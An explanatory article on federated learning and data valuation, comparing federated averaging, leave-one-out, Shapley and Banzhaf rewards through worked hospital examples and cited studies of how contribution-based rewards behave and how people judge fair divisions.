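# Collaborative fairness in federated learning: how contribution-based rewards differ from data valuation

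## What are collaborative machine learning, federated learning and data valuation each for?

In collaborative machine learning, several parties, usually organisations, pool data, model updates or whole models to train for a common task. For example, three hospitals might want a model that detects a disease in medical scans. Each has scans labelled by its own doctors, but too few, or from too narrow a range of patients, to train a reliable model alone. They cannot simply copy all their scans onto one computer. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, calls medical records a classic example of this difficulty: there may be a great many patients in total, but their records are held in separate health systems, and cost, privacy and regulation make them hard to collect in one place.

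Hospitals that train a joint model have to agree on what each of them gets out of it, and the hospital with the most useful scans may well want more than the others. Three lines of research are relevant here. Federated learning is a training method in which the parties keep their data and send only model updates to a server, which combines them. Data valuation measures how much a dataset or a single data point contributes to a model's performance. Collaborative machine learning is the setting as a whole, and it includes the problem of what to offer the parties so that they will share data. These serve different purposes, so a single project may involve all three.

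A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, sometimes many millions of them. To train it, a computer runs it on labelled examples and adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that its outputs match the labels more often. Training accuracy is the share of these examples that the model labels correctly. Since a model can score well on them by memorising, developers hold back other labelled examples from training and use them to measure test accuracy, the share of held-back examples that the model labels correctly. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, trained on 80% of the patient records from 21 Brazilian hospitals and tested on the other 20%. From here on, a "better" model means one with higher test accuracy.

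### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term federated learning for training on mobile phones. Their algorithm, federated averaging, remains a common choice for hospitals too, where it runs like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters of the model to every hospital. (With millions of phones, it picks a random fraction of them each round.)
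2. Each hospital trains the model on its own scans for a while, which changes the parameters.
3. Each hospital sends its changed parameters to the server. The scans stay where they are.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving each hospital a weight equal to its share of all the training examples.
5. The average becomes the current model, and the next round begins.

If party k has n_k of the n examples and returns the parameters w_k, the new model is the sum over all parties of (n_k / n) × w_k. For example, two parties might train a model with a single parameter. One party has 100 examples, and its training raises the parameter by 0.2. The other has 300 examples, and its training raises the parameter by 0.6. Their weights are 100/400 and 300/400, so the server raises the parameter by 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. An unweighted average would be 0.4. Averaging the changes gives the same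 model as averaging the resulting parameters, because both parties started the round from the same value.

The common starting point also affects how well averaging works. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting values and averaged them, the averaged network performed badly. When the two networks started from the same values and trained on different data, the average fitted the full training set better than either network alone.

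The weights make every training example count equally, whichever party holds it. They depend only on the number of examples, so they don't measure contribution. A hospital with 300 nearly identical scans gets three times the weight of a hospital with 100 varied ones. The only benefit a hospital gets from its weight is that the model may fit its own patients somewhat better. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the original goal as a single global model for the parties' combined data. In the standard form, every party receives that same model.

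Federated learning can be done by hand. *FedMann* (2026) describes two American healthcare providers that did this to model which bone-marrow cancer patients miss out on recommended treatment. The sites exchanged parameters through an access-controlled repository, and a coordinating site computed the weighted average and sent the model back.

### What federated learning is meant to achieve

Federated learning was originally designed around the constraints of phones. What people type and photograph is private, so the raw data never leaves the device. An update cannot contain more information than the data it was computed from, and it generally contains much less, but it can still expose private information. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model that takes word counts as its input, where an update can reveal exactly which words the user has entered. Phones also upload slowly,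 so the method makes each of them do more computing between transmissions. In their experiments, this cut the rounds of communication by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with a standard method that combines the parties' results after every training step. Phone users also differ in what they write and how much, so the method has to handle datasets that vary in size and content.

Hospitals share these aims but give them different weight. Avent and colleagues distinguish federations of devices, which may have up to ten billion members, from federations of organisations, which typically have between 2 and 100. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of federations between organisations, most of them in healthcare, finance or research. Interviewees consistently raised privacy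 law. Few named communication as a major obstacle, although much of the research literature is about reducing it.

Differences between datasets can cause problems for hospitals. In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) ran federated averaging across the university hospitals of Cologne, Essen and Leipzig, with the server in Darmstadt, to train a model that marks tissue regions on microscope slides of tumours. They measured the overlap between the model's regions and those in the reference labels using the Dice score, where 1 is a perfect match. On slides of colorectal cancer, the average score was 0.754, but scores ranged from 0.691 in Leipzig to 0.822 in Cologne. The Leipzig computer had trained on slides from Munich, while the other two had trained on slides from Cologne, and the researchers suspect that this mismatch explains the gap.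 They distributed public datasets across the three sites, so the trial tested the method and the network connections. No hospital contributed its own patients' data, and the trial did not address what a hospital should get in return for doing so.

### The same model, unequal gains

That question matters more when participants benefit unequally. Wichmann and colleagues predicted which of 17,022 patients in their 21 hospitals would die. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For each hospital, they compared the federated model with one that the hospital had trained alone. Federated averaging raised the AUC of a small neural network by 0.06 on average. The substantial gains went to hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The smallest, with 86, gained 0.37 under a variant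 in which the hospitals pool decision trees instead of averaging parameters. That estimate is imprecise because only a fifth of the 86 patients, about 17, were used for testing, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.63. At most hospitals the interval included zero, and at one the federated neural network scored 0.09 lower than the hospital's own.

Other hospital studies report similar results. *Exploring the limits of localization* (2026) found that a federated model beat the local one at the vast majority of hospitals in a national network of surgical centres, with the largest gains where there were fewest cases. *Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk* (2025), a study of skin cancer, found a 63% improvement for patients in Munich, but results for Cologne and Bonn fell by up to 2%. *Using machine learning methods to investigate the impact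 of comorbidities* (2025) covers three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. After federation, the AUC for Taipei fell from 0.96 to 0.90, while the other two branches improved. A party that already has a good model may therefore gain little from the shared one, or end up worse off if it gives up its own.

Whether this is a fault depends on the relations between the parties. Wichmann and colleagues welcome it because they regard federated learning as a way to bring equity to hospitals that are short of data. Egalitarian fairness, the requirement that a model perform about equally well for everyone, reflects much the same view. But if the three hospitals compete for patients, the largest may see the same figures as a subsidy to its rivals. Avent and colleagues wrote in 2019 that organisations in a federation may also be business competitors, and may fear that others who contribute less will receive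 the same final model. They mention two remedies, payment in money and models of different quality, both of which require somebody to find out who contributed what.

### Coalition value and solo value

Sim, Xu and Low (2022), in *Data Valuation in Machine Learning*, describe data valuation in terms of the owners' datasets, a learning algorithm that turns data into a model, and a performance metric that scores the model (or sometimes the data directly). A coalition is any group of parties. Its coalition value, written v(C) for a coalition C, is the score of the model trained on its members' pooled data. If the metric is test accuracy, v(C) is that model's test accuracy. A party's solo value is the coalition value of its data alone.

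Three hospitals can form seven coalitions: each hospital alone, three pairs, and all three together. A full valuation therefore starts from seven numbers, including each hospital's solo value. A rule is then needed to turn these into one number per hospital. The most common is the Shapley value, which averages what a hospital adds when it joins, over all the orders in which the hospitals could join.

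A coalition's value depends on the test patients as well as on the data. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of two private hospitals that pool data on diabetes. One cares most about accurate predictions for women and the other about predictions for the young. No mix of test patients will suit both, and each mix favours somebody's data. The Taiwanese figures show how much the choice of test patients can matter. On Taipei's own patients, the Taipei branch's solo value (0.96) exceeds the value of all three branches together (0.90), so the other two would appear to make the model worse. But the joint model was better for patients in Hsinchu and Yunlin.

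Sim, Zhang and colleagues avoid the quarrel over test patients by dropping the test set. They score a coalition by information gain, that is, by how far its data reduces the uncertainty about the model's parameters:

v(C) = H(θ) − H(θ | D_C)

Here θ stands for the parameters, D_C for the coalition's data, and H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Under this definition, an empty coalition has a value of zero and an extra party can never lower the value, so the odd result from Taipei could not occur. However, information gain is a stand-in for accuracy, and the paper says that test accuracy would be the better measure if all parties could agree on a test set.

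The learning algorithm also matters. Babendererde and colleagues also trained a model on all the colorectal slides in one place, and it scored 0.719, against 0.754 for federated averaging on the same slides. Twelve training cases are too few to show that federation is superior, but the result does show that the same three datasets can have two different coalition values, depending on how the model is trained. Hospitals should therefore agree on the algorithm and the metric before they argue about their contributions.

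Payment is one use for such numbers. Sim, Xu and Low describe another that involves no bargaining, in which a model's owner looks for and removes noisy or misleading training examples. A ranking is often enough for this, whereas dividing a sum of money depends on how large the values are.

### Why parties need a reason to share

Incentive research assumes that data is costly to collect and that its owners act in their own interests. Sim, Zhang and colleagues write that parties will not altruistically donate their data and risk losing a competitive edge. Their examples include hospitals, farmers who could combine crop and sensor records, and property agencies with too few sales each to predict prices well.

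In their set-up, which has become common, a trusted central party, or mediator, gathers the data, works out the coalition values and decides each party's reward. The problem is to find a reward rule that makes the parties want to take part. At a minimum, a hospital should end up no worse off than if it had worked alone, which is called individual rationality. Collaborative fairness also requires that parties who contribute more receive more, whether in money or as a better model. Federated averaging doesn't address either condition, because its weights determine only how the parties' results are combined.

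An appendix to *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the fields. It treats collaborative machine learning as the more general setting and federated learning as a narrower one, since parties can also collaborate in ways that bring data together. The three hospitals might place their raw scans on a secure data-sharing platform, or send sufficient statistics, which are summaries that contain all the information in the data needed to fit a given model. Data valuation, according to the appendix, usually scores each party's data separately and then values it relative to what the others have contributed, so a dataset that largely repeats the others' is valued less.

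They also distinguish between a few institutions and many individuals. They are interested in obtaining large datasets from a handful of companies or hospitals, whereas much of the work on data valuation assigns a value to every data point, either because each point comes from a different person or because the aim is to explain what a model has learned. This difference in scale affects whether values can be computed exactly. There are seven coalitions to evaluate with three hospitals and about a million with 20 parties, but with 1,000 individual contributors the number of coalitions has more than 300 digits, so the values can only be estimated.

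It also affects whether a mediator can track contributions. A mediator can check a hospital's identity, sign a contract with it and record what it supplied. In a federation of phones, as Avent and colleagues describe it, the server cannot address a particular device, and each device will probably take part in a training task only once. The server therefore cannot credit contributions to a participant over time. For this reason, research on contribution-based rewards mostly concerns small groups of organisations.

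| Field | Goal | Unit valued | Output | What participants receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Train without moving raw data, at low communication cost, on datasets that differ | None (the weights only count examples) | One shared model | The same model for everyone, in the standard form |
| Data valuation | Measure contribution to a model's performance | A party's dataset or a single data point | A number for each dataset or point | Nothing as such; the numbers may serve to set a payment |
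| Incentive research in collaborative machine learning | Draw data from self-interested parties | A party's whole dataset, relative to the others' | A rule for rewards | Money, or a model whose quality depends on contribution |

The activity in each row can occur without the others. The trial in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig was federated learning with no valuation or rewards. An engineer who removes mislabelled scans is doing data valuation with no other party involved. Hospitals that upload raw data to a common platform and split the proceeds have an incentive scheme without federated learning. The tasks remain separate even when people combine them. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, propose adding four layers to the ordinary training process, which respectively evaluate contributions, convert them into rewards, distribute the rewards, and track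 reputations.

Contribution estimation is very rare in working federations. Kuo and colleagues found only one real-world case, which academic researchers carried out on a system separate from the participants' own network. Their interviewees knew that the members with the least data, or the worst, stand to gain the most from a shared model. Federations usually deal with this by admitting organisations of similar size, requiring roughly equal contributions by contract, and giving everyone the final model. One platform developer thought that a federation should first ask how all members might benefit, and only then whether it needs to balance the benefits "in such a granular fashion". That is probably sound advice for three hospitals of similar size, but it does not help a large hospital and two small ones, which are unlikely to form a federation under present practice. Rewards based on contribution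 would have to prove useful to groups like these.

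## Why should a party's reward depend on other parties' data?

Suppose that three hospitals, A, B and C, have trained a joint model and now have to divide what it earns. To keep the arithmetic short, let the value of a group's data be the number of patient types it covers. Hospitals A and B both have scans of types 1 to 6. Hospital C has scans of types 7 to 10. The seven coalition values are then:

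| Coalition | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types covered | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The easiest rule is to pay each hospital its solo value: 6 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. Each hospital can then work out its reward without knowing anything about the others. But these rewards add up to 16, while the joint model is worth only 10. If the rewards have to come out of the model's value, the mediator must scale them down to 3.75, 3.75 and 2.5. Hospital C then receives the least, although it is the only one whose departure would make the model worse. If A left, B's scans would fully make up for the loss.

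### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

An obvious alternative is to pay each hospital for what the group would lose without it. Let N stand for the group of all parties, i for one party, and S for any coalition (the letter C now belongs to a hospital). N \ {i} means everyone except i, and S ∪ {i} means the coalition S after i has joined. The leave-one-out value of party i is

LOO_i = v(N) − v(N \ {i})

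For hospital A this is 10 − 10 = 0, because B and C together cover all ten types. B also gets 0, and C gets 10 − 6 = 4. The rule rewards C for having data that nobody else has, but it gives A and B nothing, even though the model would lose six of its ten types if both left.

Sim, Xu and Low give two more examples of this fault in their survey. The first is a nearest-neighbour model, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar training examples. If two owners hold identical datasets, removing one dataset changes no predictions, so both owners have a leave-one-out value of zero on any test set. The second is a regression model valued by information gain. Each additional dataset reduces the remaining uncertainty by less, so in a large enough federation every party's leave-one-out value is close to zero, even if its data is good.

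The trouble is that A's contribution depends on whether B is already there. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all six orders of joining:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In the order A, B, C, for example, A brings six types, B brings nothing new, and C brings its four. A precedes B in half of the orders, so A and B each average 3. With n parties there are n! orders, and the formula is

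φ_i = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where P is the set of parties that precede i in the order. The additions in each row of the table sum to 10, so the averages do too, and the mediator can pay them out without scaling.

When value is the number of types covered, the mediator can compute Shapley values without evaluating every coalition, by dividing the one point for each type equally among the hospitals that cover it. A and B share six points, and C keeps four. Some real models also allow a shortcut. Sim, Xu and Low report one that computes exact Shapley values for nearest-neighbour models. Otherwise, the mediator has to evaluate every coalition or estimate the values from a sample.

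The 3 is A's share of the payment for the joint model. A would refuse it if accepting meant giving up a model of its own worth 6.

### What dependence on other datasets means

Changing from solo values to Shapley values reverses the order of A and C only because of B's data. Sim, Xu and Low list this kind of dependence among the properties that a valuation may need. They compare two owners, k and j, by the difference between their values and by the ratio. Under their definition, a valuation depends on others' datasets if neither measure can be calculated from just the two owners' data, the learning algorithm and the performance metric. They consider both measures because the difference can change the owners' ranking, while the ratio determines how they divide a payment.

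In their illustration, owner i adds a copy of j's data to its own dataset. This makes j's data redundant, so k should gain relative to j. The same effect appears in the hospital example. Suppose B starts with no scans, so the Shapley values are 6 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C. If B then acquires scans of types 1 to 6, A's value falls to 3 while C's stays at 4, and the ratio of C's value to A's rises from 2/3 to 4/3. Under solo values, the ratio stays at 2/3 whatever B does.

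A's complaint is reasonable, because its scans cost as much to collect and label as before and its doctors have done nothing differently. If a reward is meant to repay effort or expense, there is no reason for it to halve when B joins. The argument for making rewards depend on other parties' data is that it draws useful data into the model. Suppose that A can afford to scan one more type of patient. Under solo value, A gains one point for any type it does not yet have. Under the Shapley value, it gains one point for a type that nobody covers but only half a point for a type that C already covers, so A has a reason to look for patients whom the model has not seen.

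Dependence alone is not enough, however. The leave-one-out value has this property as well, and it pays A and B nothing.

### Semivalues

All of these rules belong to one family. A semivalue is a weighted average of what a party adds to each coalition, with weights that depend only on the coalition's size:

φ_i = the sum over all S ⊆ N \ {i} of w_|S| × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of parties in S. No weight may be negative, and the weights of all the coalitions that i could join must add up to 1. With three hospitals, A can join the empty coalition, B alone, C alone, or B and C together, so w_0 + 2w_1 + w_2 = 1. A semivalue for three parties therefore amounts to a choice of three numbers:

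| Rule | w_0 | w_1 | w_2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, so a coalition of s parties has weight w_s = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight. The two values happen to agree for these hospitals, but they can differ considerably when there are many parties, because most coalitions are then medium-sized and so receive most of the Banzhaf weight.

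### Four conditions for a fair reward

Researchers choose among such rules by listing the conditions a fair reward should satisfy and checking which rules meet them. Sim, Zhang and colleagues use four conditions adapted from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how groups divide what they produce together. Here, r_i is party i's reward.

- **Uselessness.** A party whose data improves no coalition gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S ⊆ N \ {i}, then r_i = 0.
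- **Symmetry.** Two parties that add the same to every coalition get the same reward. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S ⊆ N \ {i, j}, then r_i = r_j.
- **Strict desirability.** If i is worth more than j to at least one coalition and never worth less, i gets more. If v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S ∪ {j}) for every S ⊆ N \ {i, j}, and the inequality is strict for at least one S, then r_i > r_j.
- **Strict monotonicity.** If a party's data becomes more valuable to at least one coalition and less valuable to none, while nothing else changes, its reward rises. Let v′ and r′ be the values and rewards after the change. If v′(S) = v(S) and v′(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) for every S ⊆ N \ {i}, and the inequality is strict for at least one S, then r′_i > r_i. The condition applies only if v′(N) > r_i, since otherwise there is no room for a higher reward.

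Solo value and leave-one-out value both satisfy uselessness and symmetry. Both violate the other two conditions, as small changes to the hospitals' data make clear. In this table, each change starts from the original data, and the rewards are in the order A, B, C:

| Data | Solo values | Leave-one-out values | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 6, 4 | 0, 0, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |
| A adds type 7 | 7, 6, 4 | 0, 0, 3 | 3.5, 3, 3.5 |
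| B has type 7 instead of type 6 | 6, 6, 4 | 1, 0, 3 | 3.5, 3, 3.5 |
| B has a new type 11 instead of type 6 | 6, 6, 4 | 1, 1, 4 | 3.5, 3.5, 4 |

When A adds type 7, it covers everything B covers plus one more type. Alone, A is now worth 7 and B is worth 6, and either of them combined with C is worth 10. Strict desirability therefore requires A to get more than B, and strict monotonicity requires A to get more than it did before. But A's leave-one-out value is still 0, the same as B's, because C already has type 7.

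Solo value doesn't measure how well a party's data complements the other parties' data. Suppose that B has type 7 instead of type 6. A and B still cover six types each, but A and C together cover ten, while B and C cover only nine. A should therefore get more than B, but both have a solo value of 6. If B then replaces its type 7 scans with scans of type 11, which nobody else has, its data becomes more useful to C and to the whole group, but its solo value stays at 6.

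Sim, Zhang and colleagues trace both failures to the coalitions that these rules leave out. A party can become more useful to a group of intermediate size without changing its solo value or its leave-one-out value. The later paper by Sim, Fan and colleagues states that any semivalue satisfies the two strict conditions when all its weights are positive. Solo value has a positive weight only for the empty coalition, and leave-one-out value only for the coalition of all other parties. The Shapley value's weights are all positive, and Sim, Zhang and colleagues prove that it meets all four conditions.

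Many other semivalues also satisfy the four conditions, and they can differ in which party gets the most. If the weights are 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10, for example, A and B get 4.2 each and C gets 4. All three weights are positive, so this rule is as fair as the Shapley value by the four conditions, yet it puts C last. The conditions don't determine whether A or C should get more because neither is at least as useful as the other in every case, since A is worth more alone but C is worth more to B.

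According to Sim, Xu and Low, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies uselessness, symmetry and two further requirements. The rewards must add up to the value of the full group, and they must be additive, which means that if the performance metric is the sum of two scores, such as accuracy on two separate test sets, each party's value must be the sum of its values under the two scores. They describe these two further requirements as sometimes unnecessary. The total does not matter if the parties will rescale the values to divide a fixed sum, and additivity is mainly a convenience for valuing data on several servers. The mathematics therefore supports the Shapley value as a fair rule, but does not give hospitals a compelling reason to prefer it to every other semivalue with positive weights.

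### A test with duplicated data

Sim, Fan and colleagues tested how redundancy affects rewards when the value comes from an actual model. They generated data from a standard artificial formula with random noise and divided it among three parties. One party had 400 data points, another had 300 points that nobody else had, and the third had 250 points, all copied from the first party. They measured a coalition's value by how much training on its data raised the log-likelihood of a held-out validation set, meaning how much more probable the correct answers became under the model.

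| Party | Solo value | Value together with the 400 points | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unique points | 0.1306 | 0.1647 | 0.049 |
| 250 duplicated points | 0.1346 | 0.1469 | 0.042 |

The party with the duplicates has a slightly higher solo value than the party with the unique points, even though the unique points improve the model more once the largest dataset is included. The Shapley value ranks the party with the unique points higher.

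The published numbers suggest that the reversal comes from what each party's data adds to coalitions with other parties. With three parties, the Shapley value includes a third of a party's solo value. For the duplicated data, that third is about 0.045, which is already more than its total Shapley value of 0.042, so its additions to the other coalitions must have been slightly negative on balance. Copies can do harm because the model counts them as new evidence and becomes overconfident. For the unique data, a third of the solo value is about 0.044, and its additions to the other coalitions raise the total to 0.049.

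This is a single example on simulated data, and the solo values differ by only 3%. The Shapley value's treatment of duplicates is perhaps more striking than the reversal, because a party that brings nothing new still receives 86% as much as the party with unique data. This happens because, as with hospital B, the average includes orders in which the copy arrives before the original. Putting more weight on large coalitions would reduce the reward for redundancy, but it would also move the rule towards the leave-one-out value, under which the original would lose its reward along with the copy.

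An earlier method rewards each party according to how much its data helps to predict the other parties' data. This makes every reward depend on others, but when there are only two parties, each one's data always helps equally to predict the other's. In the paper's two-party example, a party with 400 data points and one with 300 would receive equal rewards, although their Shapley values are 0.098 and 0.066.

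### How much depends on the score and the membership

A semivalue can be only as fair as the coalition values used to compute it, and small decisions about those values can change which party ranks first. Suppose the mediator decides that a model trained on fewer than five patient types is useless and has a value of zero. This changes only C's solo value, which drops from 4 to 0. The joint model stays the same, but the Shapley values become 3.67 for A, 3.67 for B and 2.67 for C, so C falls from first place to last.

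Such decisions are hard to avoid. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that a standard linear regression with 100 variables has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records. To value smaller groups, an analyst can defensibly either switch to a variant of the method that still works or declare those groups worthless. In experiments on individual data points, they varied the size below which a group counts as untrained, up to a tenth of the dataset. On a credit dataset, this choice moved the median point's payment by about five times the average payment, and some points' payments by up to 15 times. Within random groups containing a tenth of the points, the members' gains and losses did not simply cancel, which suggests that they may not cancel across a whole hospital's data either.

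The leave-one-out value never uses small groups, so the mediator's decision about C does not change its values of 0, 0 and 4. Its ranking also stays the same under any rescaling of the score that keeps better models ahead of worse ones. The Shapley value does not guarantee this. If the hospitals' model earns money in proportion to the square of the number of types it covers, the Shapley shares change from 30%, 30% and 40% to 26%, 26% and 48%.

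The choice between two ordinary measures of performance can matter as much. Accuracy counts all correct labels equally. The F1-score combines the share of flagged patients who are really ill with the share of ill patients whom the model flags, so it gives no credit for correctly clearing the healthy. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) ranked the points in eight public datasets by their Shapley values under each measure. It compared the rankings by Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.95 on the Breast dataset and 0.64 on Heart. On Credit it was −0.47, so points that ranked high under one measure tended to rank low under the other. Each estimate varied little over five repetitions, which rules out sampling noise as the explanation.

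Banzhaf values were steadier on most datasets, with a correlation of 0.87 on Credit, but on one dataset they were less stable than Shapley values (0.40 against 0.67). Tamine and colleagues conclude that where sensible measures produce very different rankings, this kind of valuation is not a reliable guide. That seems right for a ranking of single points. Hospitals are in a somewhat better position, because they can discuss how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm and choose the measure accordingly. They would have to choose before anyone knows the results, since a mediator who has seen them could pick whichever defensible measure favours a friend.

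Rewards also depend on who else has joined. If B leaves, A's Shapley value rises from 3 to 6. If a fourth hospital joins with scans of types 7 to 10, C's value falls from 4 to 2, below A's and B's. Sim, Xu and Low note that everyone's value must be recalculated whenever a party joins or leaves. Members therefore have a stake in who is admitted. A loses half its reward if B joins, so it might object even if B's scans would make the model a little better. By the same calculation, A would gain by registering as two hospitals, which rules about honesty would need to address.

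These examples support Diehl and Wilson's position that fairness axioms "only gain practical legitimacy through stakeholder agreement". A proof that a rule satisfies four conditions matters to hospitals that accept the conditions and the scores. Experiments can test whether people accept such conditions.

### Do people divide rewards this way?

de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people with nothing to gain to divide money among three others. In one version of the experiment, three recipients answered quiz questions to earn objects, such as a left shoe or a bicycle wheel, that were worth money only in combination with other people's objects. The remaining participants saw what each pair and the whole trio could earn, and decided how to divide the trio's total. In another version, the recipients received the same objects at random.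 A third version used a story about three musicians who could perform as duos or a trio. The researchers analysed the choices of 274 people, after leaving out 12 who had divided the money unequally even when all three recipients were interchangeable.

What each pair could earn influenced how people divided the money. In one case, the first recipient could earn $40 with either of the other two, who could earn nothing together, and all three could also earn $40. The Shapley values are $26.67, $6.67 and $6.67. In the quiz version, people gave $17.70, $11.42 and $10.88 on average, which lies between the Shapley values and an equal split. This pattern held throughout, and a mixture of the two rules explained over 97% of the variation in the average divisions. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.368 in the quiz version, 0.369 with random objects and 0.613 for the musicians.

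Sim, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier version of this experiment when they introduce their fairness conditions. On average, the participants' choices support most of these conditions. Recipients with equal contributions received about the same, more useful recipients received more, and rewards rose when a coalition that included the recipient became more valuable. The choices also fit additivity fairly well. They did not fit uselessness, because when one recipient added nothing to any group, at most about a third of the participants gave that person nothing. In the quiz version, the average gift to the useless recipient was $11.34 out of $60.

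However, no recipient in this experiment could earn anything alone, whereas hospitals can. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, d'Eon and Larson (2020) found that what each party can earn alone affects how people divide a reward. They asked online workers to divide 60 pieces of gold among three characters in a video game, and kept the answers of 75 people in one experiment and 74 in another. Some of the games had identical Shapley values but differed in whether the stronger character's advantage appeared in what characters earned alone or in what they earned in pairs. People departed furthest from an equal split when the advantage appeared in what characters earned alone.

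In the later experiment, what players could earn alone was a misleading guide to their Shapley values. In one game, two players had equal Shapley values of 25, but one could earn 10 alone and the other nothing. Most participants who did not split the gold equally favoured the player who could earn something alone. Mixtures of an equal split and the Shapley value no longer described the choices well. Symmetry still held in 87% of the relevant divisions, but additivity failed, and only 11% of the divisions gave nothing to a player who contributed nothing. A weaker condition, that no player receives less than someone who is never more useful, held in 89% of the divisions in one experiment and 96% in the other.

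Neither experiment involved people with a stake in the outcome, and the setting matters. The musicians' story moved people much closer to the Shapley value, and one of d'Eon and Larson's participants remarked that players of such games usually share their loot evenly. The two studies also suggest different answers for hospitals A, B and C. With the weight from the musicians' story, de Clippel and Rozen's mixture would still put C first, with 3.74 to A and B's 3.13 each. People who judge mainly by solo values would put A and B ahead. A mediator who proposes 3, 3 and 4 would therefore probably have to explain to A and B why they would get less than C despite having larger datasets.

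## What is data valuation used for when nobody is being paid?

A hospital that trains a model on its own scans has nobody to reward, but it may still want to know which scans help the model and which harm it. In this setting, data valuation usually assigns a value to each individual scan, and often only the ranking matters. For example, a doctor with time to recheck 100 labels just needs to know which 100 to check.

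Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, introduced Data Shapley, which treats each training example, or each source of examples, as a party and computes its Shapley value. Their experiments covered most of the uses later research has pursued. To find mislabelled examples in three datasets where 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, they inspected the examples with the lowest values first. This found the wrong labels sooner than ranking by leave-one-out values, which did about as well as random inspection on two of the three datasets.

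They also valued 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health database, by how much each helped to predict breast or skin cancer. Removing the lowest-valued patients made the predictions more accurate. They then trained a second model to estimate a patient's value from the patient's record, and used it to choose which of 2,000 other patients to add. Choosing patients this way raised accuracy faster than adding them at random. When they valued 22 health centres instead, Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age is the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age.

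A model may also have to work on data unlike its training data. Ghorbani and Zou valued training examples by their contribution to performance on the new data, then removed those with negative values and gave the most valuable ones extra weight. A classifier of skin lesions, trained on images from a web search, improved from 29.6% to 37.8% accuracy on specialists' images. A model that infers gender from photographs improved from 84.1% to 91.5% on faces balanced by sex and skin colour, and every training image with a negative value showed a man. For disease codes in veterinary notes from a different kind of clinic, accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.1%. Calculating the values required labelled examples of the new data, which the original models had not used, so part of each gain may come from this extra information rather than from the Shapley value itself.

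Ghorbani and Zou consider this measure more useful for the insight it gives into a dataset than for setting payments. Despite their paper's title, they do not propose paying people exactly the value it assigns to their data.

### A fair share can be a poor choice

Hospitals A and B both have scans of patient types 1 to 6, and C has types 7 to 10. If value is the number of types covered, their Shapley values are 3, 3 and 4. A buyer who can buy only one dataset and follows this ranking will choose C and get four types, although A or B would provide six. The Shapley value splits the credit for the six shared types between A and B, but the overlap doesn't matter to a buyer who will get only one dataset.

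The same ranking works when the buyer can afford two datasets, because the buyer takes C and either A or B and gets all ten types. The semivalue whose weights gave A and B 4.2 each and C 4 leads to the right choice of one dataset, but its top two are A and B, which cover only six types. No semivalue can rank the hospitals correctly for both budgets. Because A and B have identical data, they receive equal values, and C must rank above both, below both or level with both. The buyer needs the order A, C, B, and can find it only by measuring what each dataset adds to those already bought.

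Sometimes Shapley values give no indication of which data to choose. Suppose that C loses type 10, so that all three values are 3. They would also be 3 if each hospital covered three types of its own. In the first case A and C together cover nine types while A and B cover six, but in the second every pair covers six. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, use an equivalent example and prove that, for any two groups of data, there are two ways of scoring coalitions that produce identical Shapley values but disagree about which group is better. The calculation reduces 2^n − 1 coalition values to n numbers and may discard the information the buyer needs. Without some knowledge of how the scores behave, a choice based on Shapley values alone has no better guarantee than a guess, and the same holds for leave-one-out and Banzhaf values. However,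 this is a worst case over every conceivable score, and the scores of real models follow patterns.

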